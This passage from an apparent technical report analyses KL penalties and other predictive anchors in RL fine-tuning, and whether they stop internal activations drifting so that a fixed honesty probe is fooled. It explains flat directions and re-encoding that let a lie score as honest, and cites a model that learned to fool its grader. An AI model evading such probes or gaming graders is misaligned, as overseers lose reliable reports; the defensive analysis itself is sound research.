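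Tang and Munos show that the second way usually gives the wrong gradient. Like the gradient of a probe reward, the gradient of the divergence has two parts. One comes from changing which texts the model writes, and the other from changing the value assigned to a fixed text. Differentiating the estimate gives only the second part. For the plain log ratio, this part averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty adds noise without anchoring the model.

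GRPO's estimate is $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho = \pi_0/\pi$. Differentiating it does produce an anchor, but for a single choice the gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite direction from the intended one. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum as $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the answer with base probability 1% and a reward advantage of 1, the end points compare as follows:

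| $\beta$ | Intended penalty | GRPO's estimate in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.55% | 90.1% |

The same $\beta$ can therefore constrain the model less or more than intended. The mismatch is worse for long texts, because a loss computed token by token ignores how each token affects later ones.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the variants by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With the plain log ratio in the loss, Qwen's training became unstable at two of four values of $\beta$ and Llama's at three. Training was stable with GRPO's estimate in the loss but collapsed with it in the reward. The plain log ratio in the reward was the only variant with an unbiased gradient, and it gave better results on both mathematics and unrelated science questions. *EMA Policy Gradient*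 (2026) points out that half the squared log ratio can also be used, because differentiating it gives the correct gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

### Resetting the reference model

The penalty compares the trained model with a reference model. In the discussion so far, the reference has been the base model, but some developers replace it during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because, in long runs, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates kept shrinking. It periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and resets the optimizer's state.

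From the point of view of the formula, stalled updates are what an end point looks like, and resetting removes it. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first gives $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$ up to normalisation, the second multiplies this by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of a single run with the weaker penalty $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 1$, the answer that started at 1% reaches 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.55% after ten. A penalty with resets limits how far the model can drift from the base model in each round but not over the whole run, so it only delays the drift.

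A reference that follows the model controls how fast the model changes but gives it no fixed point to stay near. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the model as the anchor. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model.

Resets can still be useful. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models to summarise Reddit posts. They used one reward model for training and evaluated the summaries with a stronger one, which stood in for human judgment. A model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. Two of the other three models also improved, and the third, the largest Qwen model, scored about the same with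 either method.

A weaker penalty without resets did not do as well, even though the formula predicts the same end point. It reached a similar score on the training reward but a lower one on the stronger reward model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. They argue that the late part of each round moves the model into regions where small weight changes have little effect on the reward, and that the training reward is more accurate there. This is a good reason to use resets with a learned reward model. But resets don't restore the limit, and a developer who needs an old probe to keep working should be wary of them.

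### What the penalty does to true reward

Developers also use KL penalties to prevent over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human raters. They treated this model's score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

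The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each setup. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so optimisation against them could go further before the gold reward fell.

Most of these runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold reward still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier along the same curve, much like stopping the run early. The penalty increased the training reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

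The finding counts only partly against KL penalties as anchors, though it is often taken as a point against them in general. If training with the penalty settles before the peak, the model avoids the later fall, and nobody has to know when to stop training. But the penalty did not steer the model toward better answers at the same distance from the base model.

Gao and colleagues also advise against using the KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. Picking the best of many sampled answers raised the reward with much less divergence than reinforcement learning did. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

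*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found more benefit from the KL penalty than earlier work had. Models trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it, but the penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had been trained to give low scores to unfamiliar answers.

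Ackermann and colleagues also found that the penalty helped. On general instructions, their 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. They stopped both runs early based on the training win rate, so the penalty apparently gave a benefit that early stopping alone did not, although they didn't compare the two models at equal divergence. The difference was greater when a small language model graded mathematics answers. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the grader, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its real accuracy rose to 55.5%. A program that checks answers gives the model less to exploit, and several recent reasoning models were trained without a KL penalty.

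### Rare answers with very high scores

A KL penalty can fail badly if the reward has rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the outcome depends on whether the error distribution is light-tailed, meaning that large errors become exponentially rare, or heavy-tailed, meaning that they are more common.

Suppose the trained model behaves like the base model except that, with probability $q$, it gives a faulty answer whose reward is too high by $R$. If the base model gives that answer with probability $p$, the divergence is roughly $q\log(q/p)$ and the average reward rises by $qR$. With $q = 10/R$, the average always rises by 10.

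In a heavy-tailed case, $p$ might be $1/R^3$. An error of $R = 1{,}000$ then requires a divergence of about 0.15, and an error of a million requires only 0.0003. By moving to ever larger errors, the model gains the same reward with a divergence that shrinks toward zero, while giving good answers no more often than the base model did. In a light-tailed case, with $p = e^{-R}$, the divergence stays near 10 however large the error is, so the penalty remains effective.

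Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

Both reward models they checked seemed light-tailed, though one result on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by only about 0.02. They add that their proof shows such exploits exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

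Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, produced the failure in real training by deliberately making the reward heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10, which keeps the order of the answers but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the Qwen model moved away from its starting point.

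The collapse disappeared when they replaced KL with Rényi divergences of higher order, which penalise large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, KL gave almost no penalty to an error of a million, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18.4 for that error, compared with about 11.5 for an error of 1,000.

It is not known whether probe scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, so a developer can rule it out by capping the score. Keeping the score between 0 and 1 also means that, with $\beta = 1$, the odds of one answer against another can grow by at most a factor of about 2.7 at the optimum. Capping the score doesn't stop the readout from drifting, because the model can still reach the maximum score by changing its activations.

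### Measured drift in behaviour and concepts

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured both behaviour and concept directions under a KL penalty. They trained four instruction-following models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They compared supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, the same fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the reward came from checking the final answer or running tests on the code.

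Before and after training they measured 15 aspects of alignment:

- safety: refusal of harmful requests and robustness to jailbreaks
- factuality: truthfulness and hallucination
- stability of stance: consistent beliefs and sycophancy
- social harm: toxicity and bias
- controllability: corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking, survival instinct, short-sighted pursuit of reward and coordination with other AI systems
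- following instructions

Supervised fine-tuning changed these measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, with individual changes from −26 to +18 and about as many improvements as declines. Reinforcement learning changed them by 1.53 points on average. After reinforcement learning, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and measure were statistically equivalent to the starting model within a margin of 5 points, and only three had clearly shifted, all in the largest Llama model.

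Elcock and colleagues then varied the KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning. They did this for two of the models, each with 3 billion parameters, and split the measures more finely, into 112 results at each setting:

| $\beta$ | Mean drift (points) | Clearly shifted | Equivalent to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

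The remaining results were too uncertain to classify. The strongest penalty roughly halved the drift. It also reduced some of the improvements, as expected, because it applies to all changes alike.

The model drifted less during reinforcement learning than in any of these runs, even though $\beta$ was only 0.005. The coefficients aren't comparable, because GRPO computed the penalty on the model's own answers, while supervised training computed it on the fixed training text. Still, with such a small coefficient, the penalty is unlikely to explain the difference. Reinforcement learning also used a lower learning rate and fewer updates, and it trained on text to which the model already assigned fairly high probability.

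For the internal measurements, Elcock and colleagues used seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination. For each concept, they ran the model on two contrasting groups of examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices, and averaged each group's activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the concept's direction. They then divided the distance between the averages after training by the distance before, so a ratio below 1 means the averages moved closer together.

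Supervised fine-tuning reduced this ratio for several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, but changed it less for stereotypes and coordination. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the distances. A stronger KL penalty moved the reduced ratios back toward 1. In one Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.92 at higher values of $\beta$.

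That is a modest change. If a probe along this direction started with an AUROC of 0.95 and only the distance between the groups changed, its AUROC would fall to about 0.92 at the first ratio and 0.93 at the second. The ratio doesn't measure whether the direction also rotated, so we can't tell from it whether the original probe would still work.

Across the trained models and checkpoints, the change in each concept's distance correlated with the change in the matching behaviour:

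| Concept | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 |
| Refusal | +0.81 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 |
| Coordination | +0.57 |

A negative sign may only mean that the direction or the behavioural score is defined the opposite way. The correlations suggest that penalizing changes in outputs can also reduce changes in concepts, at least when ordinary training causes both. But during supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours, such as sycophancy in one model, shifted early and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away from their starting point. The representation may therefore not have returned toward the base model's even when the output has.

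Each combination of model, method and task had a single training run, so small differences between settings may be noise. The more important limitation for probe rewards is that no reward in these experiments targeted a concept readout. The models learned to solve mathematics and programming problems, and any change in the refusal direction was a side effect. The KL sweep also used only supervised training. A penalty that halves accidental drift may reduce drift much less when the reward increases as activations move along the probe's direction.

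## Which internal changes a predictive loss resists

A KL penalty limits changes in output probabilities but not in activations, and an attached probe score pushes the activations along the probe's direction $w$ at every update. A predictive loss may stop this movement or only slow it, depending on how much the model's predictions change as the activations move. For small movements, a short calculation shows which happens.

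### Curvature

Curvature is how fast a predictive loss rises when an activation or weight moves in a given direction. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives it for the KL divergence at the last layer. There the model multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get one number per token, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If training shifts the activation by $d$, the logits shift by $W_U^\top d$. The divergence from the base model is zero before the shift and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero too. The first term that matters is quadratic:

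$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d, \qquad H = W_U F\, W_U^\top, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information of the base model's token probabilities $p$. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the same formula more simply as half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with probability ½, and a change raises one logit by 1 relative to the other. The variance of the logit change is 0.25, so the divergence is about half that, or 0.125 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the base model instead gives one token 99% probability, the same change produces a divergence of only about 0.005 nats. Raising both logits equally produces none. An anchor therefore resists a change mainly at positions where the base model gives more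 than one token substantial probability and the change would alter their relative probabilities.

For a probe at an earlier layer, $H$ also includes the effect of all the layers in between. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) checked the formula by making small shifts at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of 11 models. The measured divergence was 0.95 to 1.22 times the predicted divergence, with a median of 1.000.

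The same $H$ is useful for other predictive anchors. According to *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), both directions of KL divergence have the same quadratic term, and the Fisher information is also the expected curvature of the next-token loss. But each anchor averages over its own text, so a pretraining mix and a KL penalty on chats can have very different curvature along the same direction.

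Some directions are flat, meaning their curvature is zero or close to it. Grant, Han and colleagues give a small example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$ and $2h_1 - 2h_2$, adding 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes neither result, but the output of a probe that reads only $h_1$ goes up by 1.

### A steady push against an anchor

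The following calculation is a simple derivation rather than a published result. Let $d$ be the shift in the activation on a lie, while the activations on honest answers stay where they were. The attached score gains $\alpha\, w \cdot d$, and the anchor costs $\tfrac{\gamma}{2} d^\top H d$, where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the weights the developer gives them. With learning rate $\eta$ and many small updates, the shift follows

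$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = \eta\,(\alpha w - \gamma H d).$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions that don't affect each other in this equation. Along one with curvature $k$, where the probe has component $w_k$, the solution is

$$d_k(t) = \frac{\alpha w_k}{\gamma k}\left(1 - e^{-\eta\gamma k t}\right).$$

When $k$ is positive, the shift levels off at $\alpha w_k / (\gamma k)$, the same kind of limit as in the earlier one-dimensional sketch. A larger $\gamma$ makes the shift reach this limit sooner. When $k$ is zero, the shift is $\eta\alpha w_k t$ for any value of $\gamma$.

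Suppose an activation has two dimensions, a steep one with curvature 4 and a nearly flat one with curvature 0.01. With probe $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the limits on the shift are 0.2 in the steep direction and 60 in the nearly flat one. After 100 updates, the shift in the steep direction has reached its limit, whereas it would be 8 without an anchor. The shift in the nearly flat direction is 5.71, compared with 6.0 without an anchor. From a run of this length, nobody could tell whether the anchor sets a limit in the nearly flat direction or has no effect there.

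The readout depends on the total score. Suppose the lie originally scored 2 points below a comparable honest answer. Without an anchor, it catches up after 20 updates. With the anchor, it catches up after about 52, and its score would eventually rise by 36 points. That limit is far beyond the 2-point rise at which the probe fails, so in practice the anchor only delays the failure by about 32 updates. If both curvatures were 4, the lie's score would never rise by more than 0.25, and the probe would keep ranking the two answers correctly.

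### The cheapest way to raise a score

Some probe losses don't push forever. With the loss that Libon and colleagues used, for example, the score needs to rise only by some amount $m$. The relevant quantity is then the smallest predictive cost of that rise. Minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$ subject to $w \cdot d = m$ gives

$$d = \frac{m\,H^{-1}w}{w^\top H^{-1} w}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{m^2}{2\,w^\top H^{-1} w}.$$

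Picozzi gives the same formula for steering a model's behaviour, but adds a small term to $H$ so that it can be inverted even when some directions are perfectly flat.

In the example, the shift that raises the score by 1 with the smallest increase in predictive loss is roughly $(0.006, 1.66)$, almost entirely in the nearly flat direction. It increases the loss by 0.014 nats, whereas moving straight along $w$ for the same rise in score would increase it by 1.28 nats. If both curvatures were 4, the smallest possible increase would be 2 nats, about 145 times the 0.014 nats in the example.

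A predictive loss protects a concept as far as the model's predictions depend on it. More precisely, the increase in loss needed to raise a probe's score depends much more on the flattest directions the probe overlaps with than on the average curvature along $w$. For example, if a probe has 99% of its squared length in the steep direction and 1% in the nearly flat one, raising its score by 1 adds only 0.40 nats to the loss, a fifth of what it would add if the probe had no overlap with the nearly flat direction. Before training, a developer could estimate $w^\top H^{-1} w$ for several candidate probes and choose one whose score can't rise without a large increase in loss, although nobody seems to have tried this.

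Real models leave plenty of room to reach a target with much less change to their predictions than following the gradient causes. Picozzi changed the outputs of 16 models by moving activations, once along the gradient and once along the direction that adds the least KL divergence for a given change in the target, recalculating both directions after each step. For the same change in the target, the second route accumulated between 11 and 127 times less KL divergence. The targets included a preference for true statements about capital cities and a reduction in sycophancy. These are changes in what the model outputs, so they must add some KL divergence. A probe's score doesn't have to affect the output, so raising it may well add even less.

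### How flat real networks are

Picozzi also ranked the directions at the output by curvature and found that curvature falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The direction ranked 80th has about a fortieth the curvature of the one ranked second. Picozzi measured only up to rank 80, but activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the ratio of 400 in the example is probably not extreme.

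Small changes to a network's weights can similarly alter its representations a great deal while barely reducing its accuracy. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved trained networks along flat directions, the weight changes to which the outputs were least sensitive. After each step, they took a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs. They used this method to make the representations of a vision transformer with 22 million weights as different as possible from the original ones. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the new representations resembled the original ones less than those of an untrained network did.

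This result is relevant to probe rewards because the walks were steered. To steer them, Huang and colleagues took the gradient of the property they wanted and shrank each part of it according to its curvature. Training on a reward with a predictive anchor does much the same thing, since the shift settles at $\alpha w_k/(\gamma k)$, which is largest where curvature is smallest. In small recurrent networks, steered walks changed the representation more than undirected ones while moving the weights less. So an anchor that preserves the representation well in ordinary training, where nothing targets it, may preserve it much less well when a reward does.

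Reinforcement learning may favour flat directions even without a probe. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one small update changes the outputs by at most $K$ nats, and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses, the weights move by at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. This bound grows as $\mu$ falls and disappears when $\mu$ reaches zero. For $K = 0.01$, it is 0.07 when $\mu$ is 4 and 1.4 when $\mu$ is 0.01.

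Zhu and colleagues then compared where reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had changed the weights of published models. Measuring curvature directly was impractical, so as a proxy they used the weights that remain largest in a simplified, low-rank version of each weight matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. Learning was slowest when they trained only these weights, while training mainly the others, about 70% of all weights, gave results close to those of training every weight. Independent runs from the same model also tended to change the same weights. This overlap fell to chance level in layers that they had rotated without affecting the model's outputs, so it depended on how the weights were arranged.

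This suggests that reinforcement learning tends to change a model where a predictive anchor resists least. But the evidence relies on a proxy, and the rewards mostly came from checking mathematics and code. The same updates left the main structure of the weight matrices almost unchanged, so flat directions don't have to lead to large changes in the representation when nothing rewards such changes.

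Detaching the score removes the steady push but not the randomness of training. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) studied small networks that kept training on fresh examples after their performance had stopped improving. Random variation between examples made the weights fluctuate within a narrow range in directions where the loss was curved and wander without limit where it was flat. As they wandered, the internal representations slowly rotated while performance stayed the same. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) had already described this kind of rotation.

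Random drift moves an activation much more slowly than a steady push does. Over 100 times as much training, a steadily pushed activation moves 100 times as far, while a randomly drifting one moves only about 10 times as far. Pashakhanloo found faster drift when the inputs varied more in ways irrelevant to the task. By analogy, the random web text in a pretraining mix could itself cause some drift in flat directions, though no one has measured this in a language model.

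### Re-encoding that later layers compensate for

So far, $H$ has measured the effect of moving an activation while the later layers stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the later layers usually train too. They can compensate for the change, as in the earlier example of a reversed honesty direction, and the predictive loss may then no longer resist a change along even a steep direction.

A minimal network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how. Both weights start at 1, the activation is $u$, and the output is $uv$. The probe measures $u$, the reward is $\alpha u$, and the anchor loss is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(uv-1)^2$. If only $u$ can change, it settles at $1 + \alpha/\gamma$, or 2 with the values above. If $v$ can change as well, training never settles, because $v$ stops changing only when $uv = 1$, and the anchor then has no gradient on $u$ to oppose the reward. After 100 updates $u$ is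 about 10.7, compared with 11 without the anchor, and $v$ has shrunk enough to keep the output close to 1.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses the general case for networks with two linear layers, $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe simulated random walks through such equivalent networks, and a linear readout $w$ fitted at the start soon stopped working. A refitted readout would work perfectly in this case, because $w^\top Q^{-1}$ applied to the new activations gives the old scores.

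A nonlinear network's activations can also change without changing its classifications. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its activations on 1,024 images so that they formed a picture of two elephants when plotted together. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

In a transformer, rotation is the clearest example of a change that a predictive loss doesn't resist. The layers share a running activation, and each layer reads it and adds its own output to it. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that developers can rotate this activation and adjust the weights around it without changing the model's output. The normalisation step between layers doesn't interfere, because it only divides the activation by its length, which a rotation preserves. A probe fitted before the rotation would then read a different direction.

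These examples show that compensated changes exist, but not that training will reach them. Fel and colleagues tested this in a two-layer linear model that had lost a useful feature because a fixed filter removed the direction encoding it. Gradient descent immediately began to rebuild the feature along a direction that the output layer already used. The correlation between the feature and the activation along that direction rose from 0.02 to 0.61. This setup differs from a probe reward because the filter made the old encoding useless for prediction. Still, it shows that ordinary training can re-encode a concept without any special search.

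Refitting the probe doesn't always make it work again either. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider models that compute token probabilities from a final activation and one vector per token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their activations and token vectors are varied enough, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, so a refitted linear probe works as well as the original. This guarantee no longer holds if the probabilities differ even slightly. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small, although no linear map connects their activations. They do this by making both models extremely confident, which is also when curvature is low. They don't show that reinforcement learning produces such pairs, and in their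 synthetic experiments wider networks tended to have more similar representations.

### When many computations use the same activation

A change to an activation is harder to compensate for when more of the network depends on that activation. According to *ARO* (2026), rotating a transformer's running activation leaves the output unchanged only if the token embeddings, every layer and the output matrix share the rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that a rotation without these adjustments changes what the model computes. To preserve the output, training would have to change all these weights together, and any partial change makes predictions worse.

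Suppose we extend the two-weight network so that $n$ later weights all use the activation $u$, and the anchor pulls each of their outputs toward 1. With a strong anchor, $u$ at first grows at only $1/(n+1)$ of the speed it would have without one. With the earlier values, doubling $u$ takes 10 updates without an anchor, about 12 with an anchor and one later weight, and about 300 with an anchor and a hundred later weights. So widespread use of a representation slows its drift considerably, but doesn't limit how far it can drift, because the weights can still adjust together. If even one later weight is frozen, though, $u$ settles at 2 again.

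Evidence from trained networks supports this. Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers on different numbers of classes. With more classes, a smaller share of directions was flat, and the directions they followed had higher curvature. Even the smallest network on the hardest task had a large share of flat directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to compute several logic functions at once and counted the valid interpretations of their internal computations. The count fell as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear decline beyond four.

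*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that a system must represent the underlying facts in a form a linear probe can read if it does well on enough different classification tasks. The proof doesn't determine which direction the probe must use, so it supports expecting a refitted probe to work but gives little evidence about whether the original probe still would.

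Some directions seem to stay in place. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained transformers and found that directions tied to shared input and output weights lined up across models, while directions in the interior layers were rotated. The same pattern appeared between checkpoints of a single training run. A probe direction that overlaps strongly with the token embeddings may therefore be more stable than one that exists only in the middle of the network, especially if the developer freezes the embeddings. This is a guess from the pattern, and directions for abstract concepts such as honesty may overlap little with the embeddings.

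### Where the approximation ends

All the formulas with $H$ assume small changes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that the true divergence can be larger or smaller than the quadratic estimate. In Picozzi's experiments, the advantage of the lowest-divergence route was 92% of the predicted value for the smallest steps, 86% for medium ones and 76% for the largest, so the prediction was still useful but less accurate for larger steps.

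A predictive loss may fail to limit large shifts, even in directions where it is curved. If training changes the difference between the logits of the two equally likely tokens from the earlier example by 10, the quadratic estimate of the divergence is 12.5 nats. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is only 0.69 nats, which is the most it can reach when the two tokens start out equally likely. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, is 4.3 nats and keeps rising as the logit difference grows.

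If the reward gains $\alpha$ for each unit of shift, the usual penalty can limit the shift only if $\alpha$ is below about $0.22\gamma$. Above that threshold, the shift passes the point where the penalty is steepest and keeps growing. For the opposite divergence, the threshold is $0.5\gamma$. Positive curvature at the starting point therefore limits the shift only if the reward is weak enough for the model to stay near that point. Capping the probe's score would also help limit the shift, because shifting further would earn no more reward once the score reached the cap.

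Flat directions also shift as the model changes. Huang and colleagues had to recompute them repeatedly because a direction that was flat at the start eventually began to affect the outputs. This can help the anchor, since a change that doesn't raise the predictive loss at first may raise it later. But new directions can also become flat, and a measurement on the base model would miss them.

### Testing for a limit by training longer

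Measuring $H$ for a large model is difficult, and it leaves out compensation by later layers. A developer can test the anchor more directly by keeping its coefficient fixed, training for longer, and checking whether the readout's error levels off. In the earlier example, the shift in the nearly flat direction would look like this, next to a perfectly flat one with the same push:

| Updates | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0 |
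|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 24 |
| 1,600 | 47.9 | 96 |
| 6,400 | 59.9 | 384 |

The two are almost the same at 100 updates, where random variation between runs could easily hide the difference, but the difference is obvious at 1,600. Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of this test for benchmark scores when they doubled the length of InstructGPT's training, and they found a small further decline. Fel and colleagues leave the effect of training duration on probes to future work.

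Several things can make drift appear to level off when the anchor isn't responsible:

- Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate to zero, which stops all movement. The test needs a constant learning rate.
- AUROC can't fall below zero, so it stops falling once the readout has failed completely. The gap between the average scores of honest and dishonest texts is more informative.
- A capped score or a loss that reaches zero stops pushing once the model satisfies it. The readout may have failed by then.

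The developer should also repeat the runs without the anchor. If the error levels off at the same value with and without the anchor, the anchor didn't cause this. The reference model must stay the same throughout the test.

No test can fully rule out slow drift. A direction with curvature $k$ needs about $3/(\eta\gamma k)$ updates to get within 5% of its limit, which is 3,000 updates for a curvature of 0.01 and 30,000 for 0.001. A readout that holds for 1,000 updates is therefore weak evidence about a run of 10,000. The test should be at least as long as the planned run, with the probe checked at regular intervals. A developer who later extends the run has to check the probe again.

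## Language drift: when fluent text loses its meaning

Language drift is the change in how a model uses words when it trains on a reward that doesn't depend on ordinary usage. It is similar to readout drift but easier to see, because people can check whether English words still have their usual meaning but can't look up the meaning of a hidden activation. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups studied language drift in models that passed each other English sentences. These experiments are useful here because they compare several kinds of anchor on the same task, though most of the models were tiny by today's standards and the work is now mainly of historical interest.

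### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two small translation models in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. The sender translated French into English, and the receiver translated the sender's English into German. They first trained each model separately on translated TED talks. Then they trained the pair together on image captions in French and German, without the English versions. The receiver learned to predict the correct German from the sender's message. The sender's reward was the log probability that the receiver gave to the correct German, so the message did not have to be English.

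They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts how many of the words and short phrases in a machine translation also appear in a human one, and penalizes translations that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. BLEU doesn't check grammar or meaning directly. In this game, French-to-German BLEU measures success at the task, and a fall in French-to-English BLEU indicates drift.

With the reward alone, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The messages became repetitive, and some words took on new meanings. One sender wrote "punk" in 15 of 35 captions that should have said "child", although no training text linked the two words. In the published examples, the receiver still correctly wrote "Kind", the German word for "child".

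Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the sender's reward. The language-model term was the log probability of the English message under a separate language model. The grounding term came from a model that matches captions with images, and was higher when the message fitted the picture.

| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
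| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language model | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
| With both | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |

The ranges come from language models trained on different text. For English, a model trained on Wikipedia articles helped least and one trained on image captions helped most. Both terms also improved the German, so the anchors did not reduce task performance in this case.

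### Fluency without meaning

Lee and colleagues concluded that the language-model term preserves syntax but not meaning, and that preserving meaning requires grounding. The BLEU scores support this only weakly. Training on the reward had lowered English BLEU by 14.80 points, and the language-model term recovered between 9.25 and 12.67 of them. Adding grounding recovered only another 1.1 to 2.0 points, and the standard deviation across three runs of the same setup was as high as about 1.9 points. A significance test favoured grounding, but it compared sentences from one run with grounding and one without, so it doesn't account for differences between runs.

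Their count of individual words is better evidence. For each word in the human English translation of a TED talk, they checked whether the sender had produced the same word:

| Training | "To" | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| With a language model | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| With both | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

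The language-model term brought back function words such as "to" and "the", but nouns and verbs hardly changed and adjectives got worse. This fits their conclusion and suggests that BLEU recovered so much partly because function words appear in almost every phrase. However, the count treats a good synonym as a miss, and without figures for the original sender we can't tell how many nouns and verbs the sender had lost because of the reward.

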